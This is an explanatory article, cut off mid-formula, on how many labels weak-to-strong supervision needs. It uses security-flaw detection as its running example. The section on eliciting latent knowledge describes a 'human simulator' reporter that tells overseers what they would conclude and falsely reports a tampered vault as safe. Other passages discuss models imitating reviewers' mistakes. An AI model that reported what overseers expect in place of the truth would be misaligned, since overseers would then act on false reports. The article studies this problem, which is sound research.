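# How much oversight data is enough to supervise a stronger AI model

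## What it means to supervise a stronger model with few labels

Developers train AI models partly on examples of the behavior they want. A person writes the examples or judges the model's attempts, and can normally tell a good answer from a bad one. Supervision gets harder when the model is better at the task than the person. The supervisor can then judge only some cases, gets some of those wrong, and often can't tell which. Researchers in weak-to-strong supervision study how a model might still learn what such a supervisor wants, including how much data that takes.

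Suppose a company wants a model to flag security holes in code that AI systems have written. Each label is a verdict on whether one piece of code has a hole or is safe. A security expert has time to judge 50 pieces carefully. For the same money, a novice programmer can judge 5,000 but will make errors. The expert's verdicts are trusted labels, which are expensive and which everyone treats as correct. The novice is a weak supervisor who produces weak labels, and the model that learns from them is the strong student.

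The novice's errors will probably be systematic. Programs in C often reserve memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of one item. If the number is large enough, the product overflows and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and later writes outside it. The line looks ordinary, so a novice may approve it every time. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found this multiplication without an overflow check in code from all seven language models they tested. Automatic checkers are a poor substitute for the expert here, since six standard tools together caught only two of 90 security holes that a mathematical solver had proved exploitable.

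The model may already be better at recognizing such holes than the novice, and perhaps than the expert. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70. The evidence is limited because every piece had a hole, so a model that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. Blain and Noiseux also run a security firm, and the models they tested are now old. Still, the result suggests that a model can write a hole into a program and recognize it when asked to look.

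That knowledge comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, including code and discussions of code. Nobody labels this text for the task. Developers can then adapt the pretrained model to a task in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on task examples and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few labeled examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.

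How many labels the company needs depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model already has the concept of an exploitable program, the labels only have to elicit it. Otherwise they have to teach the concept, and a novice who cannot see the overflow cannot provide labels that do so. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical model of the favorable case, in which training on a weaker model's labels brings out a feature that the stronger model acquired in pretraining. Whether a given real task fits this case has to be tested.

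### The 2023 experiment

This kind of supervision is hard to test directly because nobody has correct answers to score against in the cases of most interest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels, including the errors. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, which is roughly how well it can do the task when its supervision is right.

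Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test cases, the student on 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The measure is relative, so a supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.5, even though the student gained only 1 point out of a possible 2. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, which the experimenters had and the code company mostly lacks.

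Burns and colleagues ran the comparison on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language datasets, which the team converted to yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%.

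Results were weaker on chess puzzles. PGR could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. The worst results came from reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task was the closest to how developers train assistants, and the team concluded that plain fine-tuning on human-level supervision would probably not be enough for models well beyond human level.

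Later work has surpassed these numbers, though the gap they measured remains. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the same problem with two small open models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but gave no significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training.

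The agents' search for a method relied on trusted labels, which is a problem for anyone who has few of them. The student never trained on those labels, but the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a scorer that held the correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between students trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and proposes to narrow it by learning which weak labels to trust.

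None of this establishes how many labels a student needs. In the 2023 experiment, each chess student trained on 50,000 weak labels, and each language student trained on labels for half of a benchmark's examples. An expert with 50 verdicts can supply only a thousandth as many labels as each chess student had.

### Too few labels, and too many

Suppose that in the expert's 50 pieces, every insecure program is written in C and every safe one in Python. The labels then fit "has a security hole" and "is written in C" equally well, so they underspecify the intended concept. The model will learn whichever rule its earlier training makes easier to learn. More labels help only if they include programs for which the two rules give different answers, such as a safe C program.

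In that case the expert can easily find the missing example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case where the supervisor cannot. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and people watch through a camera. The system can predict the results of its own plans, including plans that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The owners train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on simple situations that people fully understand, so that every label is right.

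Two different reporters would fit this training data perfectly. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and outputs that. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right, so no number of further examples from those simple situations can distinguish them. Their answers differ when a plan is good enough to fool the camera, because the human simulator then wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

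For the code company, the translator's rule is "an attacker could exploit this program" and the simulator's rule is "our reviewer would flag this program". The reviewer's mistakes favor the simulator's rule. When the novice reviewer passes a program with an overflow as safe, the label contradicts the translator's rule but fits the simulator's. If the novice is wrong on one label in ten, about 500 of 5,000 labels contradict the rule the company wants. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers, the error rate in the data must be well below one in 10,000. A learner that needs fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate, which is a reason to care about small datasets even where labels are cheap.

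This shows only that a model could learn the simulator. The report looks for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, and it says it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. It is fairly optimistic that people will reduce or work around data errors, and more concerned about the case in which the labels are perfect and training still picks the wrong rule.

The students in the 2023 experiments did not simply copy their supervisors, but this result may be too encouraging. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models had no particular reason to have learned how a small model errs, whereas a model that has read a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human reviewer would say. If so, it would learn to imitate its reviewers more easily than the students could learn to imitate their supervisors.

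According to the paper, a student that fits unlimited weak labels should reproduce the supervisor exactly, giving it a PGR of zero. Real training stops well short of this, but in the paper's experiments with large gaps between the models, accuracy started to fall before the student had gone through the data once.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compares learning from a weaker supervisor to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught, because it cannot predict the typos. Exact imitation can be demanding, just as an emulator needs a far more powerful machine than the old game console it copies. According to the essay, though, a strong enough student with enough data would probably learn the typos too.

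*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes linear regression in which a student learns only from a teacher's predictions. Even when the two have the same capacity, the student can beat the teacher if the number of predictions falls in the right range. Too few predictions give the student too little signal, and too many make it take on the teacher's noise. In some settings the range covers every number below the model's parameter count, and in others it splits in two. When the student has more features than the teacher, extra labels can help under some conditions. It is therefore worth checking whether more weak labels eventually hurt in a given case, since they don't always.

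In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a simple model with 85.1% test accuracy labeled 75 examples for a more capable network. The network fitted all 75 labels perfectly but still scored close to its teacher on new cases, and it beat the teacher only when trained on larger sets. It had no pretraining, so 75 is a poor guide to how many labels a language model would need. A student trained on far too many weak labels can also end up at its supervisor's accuracy, so the company cannot tell from a PGR near zero alone whether to buy more labels or stop.

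### Three meanings of "enough"

When the company asks whether it has enough labels, it may have any of three goals in mind, and these can require very different numbers of labels.

A supervisor may want enough labels to identify the concept, so that the intended rule fits them and rival rules do not. This can take very few labels. Suppose the intended rule is "is insecure" and the rival is "looks sloppy". One correctly labeled program that is sloppy but secure does more to rule out the rival than a thousand that are sloppy and insecure, because those fit both rules. Whether the labels are enough depends on whether they cover the cases where the plausible rules differ, and whether the supervisor labels those cases correctly.

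Enough labels may mean enough to reach a target accuracy. A model can have the right idea of a security hole and still apply it unreliably, and more practice may then help. But a model can also reach the target with the wrong idea. If one program in ten has a hole, and the novice labeling the programs misses a fifth of the holes and makes no other mistakes, a model that copied the novice perfectly would be right on 98% of programs. It would still miss every hole the novice misses, and catching those holes was the reason for wanting a stronger model.

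Or the company may want enough labels to verify the result, which can take more than either of the other two goals. It has to be able to trust these labels and keep them out of training. If it uses all 50 of the expert's labels for testing and the model gets every one right, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is much greater for security holes. If one program in ten is insecure, the 50 include about five holes, and a model that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of holes in general, at the same confidence level.

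No number of weak labels can reliably show whether a student will outperform its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for students that learn linearly and are measured by squared error, a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good the student will be. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which of the supervisors' errors it can learn. The paper also constructs two situations that look identical without correct labels, even though the student does better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any procedure that uses only the weak supervisors' answers will misjudge at least one of these situations at least half the time. Trusted labels can distinguish them, and in this setting the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how the resulting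 students differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

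## Estimating how many examples a task needs

The code company wants to know how many verdicts to buy. That depends first on whether the verdicts have to elicit a concept the model already has or teach it a new one, since teaching takes far more of them. The company can't tell which case it is in from the model's score before training, because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score.

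### Counting the labels that settle a rule

The number of examples needed is easier to estimate for elicitation. Suppose the model already has the intended rule, but the company's labels could mean any of 1,024 rules, such as "is exploitable", "looks sloppy" or "is written in C", all equally plausible at first. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, identifying one rule takes 10 bits. If the expert labels a program that half the rules classify as insecure, the label eliminates 512 rules. A second program that splits the remaining rules in half leaves 256, and ten such programs leave one.

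The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidate rules. Twenty labels can pick one rule out of about a million if each eliminates half of those remaining, so a long list of candidates doesn't by itself require much data. The choice of programs matters more. If only a tenth of the remaining rules disagree with the rest about each program, a correct label gives 0.47 bits of information on average, and getting 10 bits takes at least 21 labels. Labeling a program on which all the remaining rules agree gives no information about which rule is right.

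Random mistakes also raise the count. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, it can convey at most $1 - H(e)$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy:

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The company then needs at least about $10/(1-H(e))$ labels. That comes to 19 at a 10% error rate, 36 at 20% and 85 at 30%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no number is enough.

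These figures are minimums, and simple methods need more. Suppose five novices vote on each of the ten programs, which takes 50 labels, and each novice errs at random 10% of the time. The chance that all ten majority verdicts are right is about 92%, compared with 75% for three novices per program. This calculation doesn't apply if the mistakes are not random. If all the novices approve the same overflow, voting won't correct the mistake, and with enough of their labels the data will favor the wrong rule.

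Nobody can list the rules inside a real model, and they won't be equally plausible. An ideal learner can account for the unequal plausibility by giving each rule a starting probability. If the intended rule starts with probability $p$, the learner needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to settle on it, which is 2 bits if $p$ is one in four and about 20 if it is one in a million. Elicitation takes few bits when pretraining has made the intended rule likely. Teaching takes many more because the model would have to assemble the rule from parts, which makes the rule's starting probability very small.

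### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues at Berkeley and Anthropic propose excess description length (EDL), a way to measure these bits in a real model without listing any rules.

To compute it, the developers go through the training examples in order. Before the model trains on an example, they note the probability it gives to the example's label and convert this to a cost in bits. A label to which the model gave 50% costs 1 bit, one at 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one at 10% costs 3.3 bits. The model then trains on the example, and they move on to the next. When training has finished, they measure the average cost of a label on new test examples. EDL is the sum of the training costs minus $n$ times this final test loss:

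$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the probability the model assigns after training on the first $i-1$ examples, $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss.

Suppose encoding five labels during training takes 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, a total of 2.8. If the finished model still needs 0.2 bits for each new label, five new labels would take 1 bit, so the EDL is 2.8 - 1 = 1.8 bits. The subtraction removes whatever the model still can't predict after training. If the labels are coin tosses, each takes about 1 bit in both training and testing, so the EDL is about zero even if the model memorizes the training set.

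The ideal learner with 1,024 equally likely rules has an EDL of 10 bits once correct labels have ruled out all but one. The total is the same whether ten labels contribute 1 bit each or one label contributes all 10. Donoway and colleagues call the one-label case hypothesis collapse. For example, if only one of the 1,024 rules calls a program insecure and the expert labels it insecure, that label eliminates the other 1,023 rules.

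The company can't plan on this, because the expert will call that program safe in all but one case in 1,024, and a "safe" verdict removes only one rule. On average, labeling such a program yields about a hundredth of a bit. Donoway and colleagues say that one yes-or-no label can add at most 1 bit to EDL. That limit holds for the average label, but by their own formula a very surprising label can add more. Richer labels make collapse easier. A model asked for 2 + 2 might answer "4", write "2 × 2" or remark that this is a simple addition problem, and one written example shows which kind of answer the user wants.

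Their coupon-collecting case is closer to teaching. Suppose a model must see an example of each of $n$ separate concepts before it can do a task. If the examples arrive at random and all the concepts are equally common, covering them takes $n(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n})$ examples on average, or roughly $n \log n$. For 50 kinds of security hole, this is about 225 insecure programs. If only one program in ten has a hole, the expert would have to review about 2,250 programs. Fifty insecure programs drawn at random would cover only about 32 of the 50 kinds, but 50 chosen deliberately could cover them all.

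These two cases should differ in how much each new example adds as the dataset grows. In elicitation, each example adds less than the one before from the start, while in teaching, the contribution per example can rise until the model has seen nearly all the concepts, then fall. Answer format can make teaching look like elicitation, because a model quickly learns how answers should begin, so the contribution per example starts high and then drops. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer.

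EDL can also be small when the rule being learned is important. If a rule saves 1 bit on each program it applies to, but applies to 1% of programs, learning it lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits. The rule for spotting the overflow that the novice misses could be of this kind.

### Experiments with very few examples

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, applies this measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance.

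The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. In their preview of the results, Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a skill in advance, such as multiplication in operator notation, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and lowered the information threshold by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since only the preparation differed, this supports the view that prior knowledge caused the drop. The company could get a similar effect by having the model study material on memory errors before it sees any of the expert's verdicts.

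*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limited the number of trainable parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The idea goes back at least to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which got RoBERTa to 90% of its full fine-tuned performance by adjusting 200 numbers. A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, so the pretrained model must already have contained most of what it needed. A hundred labels may still not be enough, because finding the right values for a few parameters may take a lot of data.

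Three other experiments cut the number of examples directly. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance from as few as 29 solutions. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out solutions. They seem to have learned what a worked solution looks like without getting better at solving problems. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a number measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

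In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the team also made it think for longer. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 16, which is no real difference from 15 on so few problems. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave only 11, and a set chosen only to cover many topics gave 8. The team thinks the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning activated this ability.

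The saving here was mostly in computing time, which fell from 394 graphics-processor hours to 7. To select the 1,000 hard questions, the team had first checked two models' answers to some 50,000 questions against reference solutions, and a company with 50 verdicts has no such pool. Each example also contains far more information than a verdict, because it is a long piece of reasoning. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the examples' answers correct, and the team kept the others because it wanted to convey the process of reasoning. With so many answers judged wrong, it seems unlikely that the student was learning mathematics from them.

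*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme result. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training on one problem this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

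Labeling one problem takes a person little work, but the model made more than a thousand attempts at it in every training step, for well over a thousand steps, so the checking program issued more than a million rewards. Most of the other problems that the team tried individually also raised the score by about 30 points or more. The main exceptions were one with a wrong label and one that was too hard for the model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, training on one problem raised the score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on the full set raised it only to 43.2%, so the small gain wasn't due to a lack of examples.

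### When the concept is missing

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the 1,000-example result that no amount of later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This is close to true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out a capability the model already has. But later training can also teach new capabilities, and a small experiment on the number zero shows how this differs from eliciting existing ones.

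Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 on web text after removing mathematical symbols and nearly all digits, so numbers appeared mainly as words. They then trained it on 10,000 single-digit addition and subtraction problems that never used zero as a number; the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 or 20. The model failed on problems like 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, however long it trained. Models without the language pretraining failed too, as did two open models with a billion parameters when they had to learn new symbols for the digits.

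The researchers next mixed 1 to 1,024 problems with zero into the training set. With 64 of them, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and it needed 1,024 to get reliably past 90%. Language pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by an average of 48.5%.

These models are small, and zero is an unusually hard number to generalize to. When the team held out digits in the middle of the range instead, the models generalized to them much more easily. Still, the result is a useful contrast with the one-problem experiment, where a second example added little because the model could already do most of what the test required. Here the model showed no grasp of the concept until the examples supplied it, and accuracy then rose with the number of examples. Pretraining helped even though it had not included the concept, so teaching and elicitation are better seen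 as two ends of a scale than as separate categories.

### Forecasting from a pilot

A company could label a few examples first and try to predict how many more it needs. Guessing is unreliable because the number varies widely between tasks. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with between 50 and 5,000 correct labels. Some tasks needed a few dozen examples to approach or exceed human performance, and others needed thousands. Performance on some tasks barely improved until the model had a certain number of examples, then improved quickly. Accuracy before training did not predict which tasks would need few examples.

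The method forecasts how much data a task needs using 32 labeled examples. To choose them, it runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabeled examples and picks 32 from the 10% on which the model is least confident. For each one, it computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. If the directions agree, the examples teach the model similar things, and a small dataset should be enough. If they conflict, the task probably needs more data. The method converts the amount of agreement into a predicted learning curve, using a formula fitted to the other 29 tasks.

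The predictions were useful but rough. The rank correlation between the measure of agreement and the true data efficiency was 0.675. Efficiency is the area under the learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average error was 8.6%. Because the curve has a logarithmic axis, an error of that size can greatly change the estimated number of examples. If the predicted area is 0.5, the model should make half its possible gain by about 70 examples, but an error of 0.086 either way moves this to roughly 25 or 185.

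The method also assumes correct labels, a plateau by 5,000 examples, and performance that never falls as data grows, which may not hold under weak supervision. It sets the ceiling at human performance or at the best score seen within 5,000 examples. The human figure may be too low for a model better than its supervisors. The company would also use 32 of the expert's 50 labels on the estimate, though it could reuse them for training.

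Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, describe a pilot that tests more directly whether a model already has the ability. The task was to match medical terms with their code numbers, such as ataxia with HP:0001251. Before training, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its output, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. The model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data and the others after 11.4. Training on one set of facts rarely helped with others. The model gave the right code at some point during training for only 5.8% of the 379 gene terms that it had not trained on and did not know at the start. For arbitrary facts like these, a task needs about as many examples as there are facts.

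This kind of sampling takes little effort, but it works because a model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit code by luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is only guessing will be right about 25 times in 50, so the code company would do better to ask the model for an input that makes the program fail, and then run the program on it. Even then, 50 failed attempts are weak evidence that the model can't find such an input, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 50 about 60% of the time.

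Fine-tuning on a small sample and extending the trend can also mislead. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on a larger model's solutions to competitive programming problems. As the data grew, performance first fell and then rose faster than a logarithmic trend would predict. A team that stopped while performance was falling would have concluded that more data was harmful. A flat pilot result therefore doesn't prove that more data won't help. The company should be similarly careful with an early jump, since it may only reflect the model learning the format.

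### When a higher score misleads

A much better score after training on a few examples is not enough to infer that the model has learned the intended concept. Wang and colleagues tested part of this inference by changing the label on their single training problem. The problem asks for a wind speed, and the answer is about 12.7, though the dataset gives 12.8. They also trained with no reward for answers, using only a term that encourages varied output.

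| Training on the one problem | MATH500 score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36.0% |
| Original label, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More accurate label, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong label the model could learn to give, 4 | 57.0% |
| Absurd label the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| No reward, varied output only | 63.4% |

The correct label beat every alternative by at least 9 points, but the model gained 27 points even with no information about correct answers. Much of the improvement came from format. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a stray word until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer. The plausible wrong label did more harm than the absurd one because the model could learn to produce it. This result comes from one problem and one small model, but it suggests that a supervisor's predictable mistakes are worse than noise.

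Larger models have shown the same effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, another open model, improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the training procedure amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review doesn't settle on an explanation, partly because other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

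*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a version of the same Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions gained very little from this training, which fits the view that the first version's starting score understated its ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out how much ability a model has but doesn't yet show. The company could estimate this way how much improvement it can get before it takes up any of the expert's time.

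In security reviews, a score can be misleading for an even simpler reason. Suppose one program in ten has a security hole and the untrained model flags half of all programs at random, so it is right half the time. A few labels could teach it that holes are rare. It would then flag nothing and be right 90% of the time, a gain of 40 points, without finding any holes.

An easy control is to shuffle the labels among the training programs and train again. Shuffling keeps the answer format and the share of insecure programs but breaks the link between each program and its label, so any gain that remains did not come from that link. If the gain disappears, it depended on the link, but the model may still have learned "looks sloppy" or "our novice would flag this". EDL can't rule this out either, because it measures how well the model predicts labels, not why. If the novice labels both the training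 and the test programs, EDL will count the model's success in predicting the novice's overflow mistakes as information learned.

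## Putting the examples in the prompt

The quickest way for the code company to use its verdicts is to paste a few of them into the prompt, above the program it wants judged. This takes no training, and the company can swap an example and see the effect within minutes.

Examples in a prompt can help in two ways. They can show the model which of the tasks it already knows to do. If a prompt shows five programs labeled "insecure" or "safe", the model may recognize a security review and rely on what it learned in pretraining, so one wrong verdict may do little harm. Examples can also teach the model a new mapping from inputs to labels. The model has to learn one if the labels are "blue" and "green", or if the company wants to apply an in-house rule that no public text describes. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) suggest that models first solve the task and then map the answer onto the prompt's label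 words. If so, changing "true" and "false" to "cat" and "dog" affects only the second step.

Using a prompt to select a task suits a weak supervisor, because the model supplies the skill that the supervisor lacks. However, the prompt may select the wrong task.

### Examples that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which rule a model follows when its examples fit more than one. Each prompt had 16 examples. In one case, the eight labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and the eight labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so sentiment and topic predicted the labels equally well. The model then labeled 1,200 items for which the two rules give different answers. For example, a positive restaurant review would get a 1 if the model followed sentiment and a 0 if it followed topic.

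The team built such prompts for four tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task paired the dataset's standard label with a rival feature, such as length, capital letters or a particular word. They tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which had only pretraining, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

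Both models strongly favored sentiment over most of the alternatives, and neither showed a clear preference on toxic comments. But on the two tasks that compare texts, davinci tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the rival feature. The table shows the share of test items on which each model used that feature, averaged over tasks and features.

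| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (labels 0 and 1, no instruction) | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A one-line explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced by ones that fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

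The last row is the most worrying for a supervisor. A single separating example should be enough, but with eight in the prompt, text-davinci-002 still used the intended rule on only about half the test items. Changing the two label words required no extra data and worked slightly better.

The effects vary widely between features, which the averages don't show. When the intended rule was whether a sentence came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the rule was sentence length, the same change lowered the score by 4.5 points. For a rule about negation, an instruction added 28.7 points and the eight separating examples added 0.7.

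These models are long out of date, and so are the percentages, but the easy fixes are still worth trying first. The code company should label its programs "exploitable" and "not exploitable" instead of 1 and 0, and say in the prompt that neat-looking code can still be exploitable.

### Whether the labels have to be right

If examples mainly select a task, wrong labels might not matter much. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that they mattered little in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text usually lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. Using more than eight examples helped little, even with correct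 labels. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly convey what the inputs and labels look like, and that the ability to do the task comes from pretraining. They warned that prompting might therefore fail on tasks the model hasn't already learned.

There were exceptions even then. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

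Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead of randomizing them, marking every positive review in the prompt negative and vice versa. They used 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. text-davinci-002 was right 90.3% of the time with correct examples but only 22.5% of the time with every label flipped, so it had largely adopted the reversed meaning. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance with flipped labels.

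Size was not the only factor. Google's largest PaLM model dropped to 31% with flipped labels, but the versions trained to follow instructions never did worse than guessing. Yet text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions, so the details of the training seem to matter, and a large model won't necessarily follow unusual labels.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels and decoded a provisional answer after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two diverged after about layer 13, and accuracy with wrong examples then declined. Over 14 datasets, the full model scored 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. Switching off the layers after the 16th raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7% and lowered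 accuracy with correct examples by only 1.5 points.

GPT-J's middle layers thus produced better answers than its final output. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the loss in accuracy to a few attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of the prompt) that were copying the false labels. But 47.7% is still far below 65.5%, so using the middle layers' answers recovers only part of the loss. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

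### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments using different kinds of wrong labels. On a yes-or-no task, random labels are right half the time, so sixteen of them tend to favor neither the intended mapping nor its opposite. The model then falls back on its prior, which is usually right for something like movie reviews. Flipped labels all support the opposite mapping, so the evidence for it grows with each example. This fits Halawi and colleagues' comparison, in which 40 examples with random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 15 points and 40 with flipped labels lowered it by 28.

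The number of examples also matters, and adding more can change the model's behavior abruptly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe in-context learning with a formula that combines a prior with accumulating evidence. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers in the voice of a persona the model rarely adopts, such as a narcissist. Its behavior barely changed at first, then switched quickly and leveled off, all within 128 examples. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data.

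*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a formula of the same kind and gives the point at which the model switches:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

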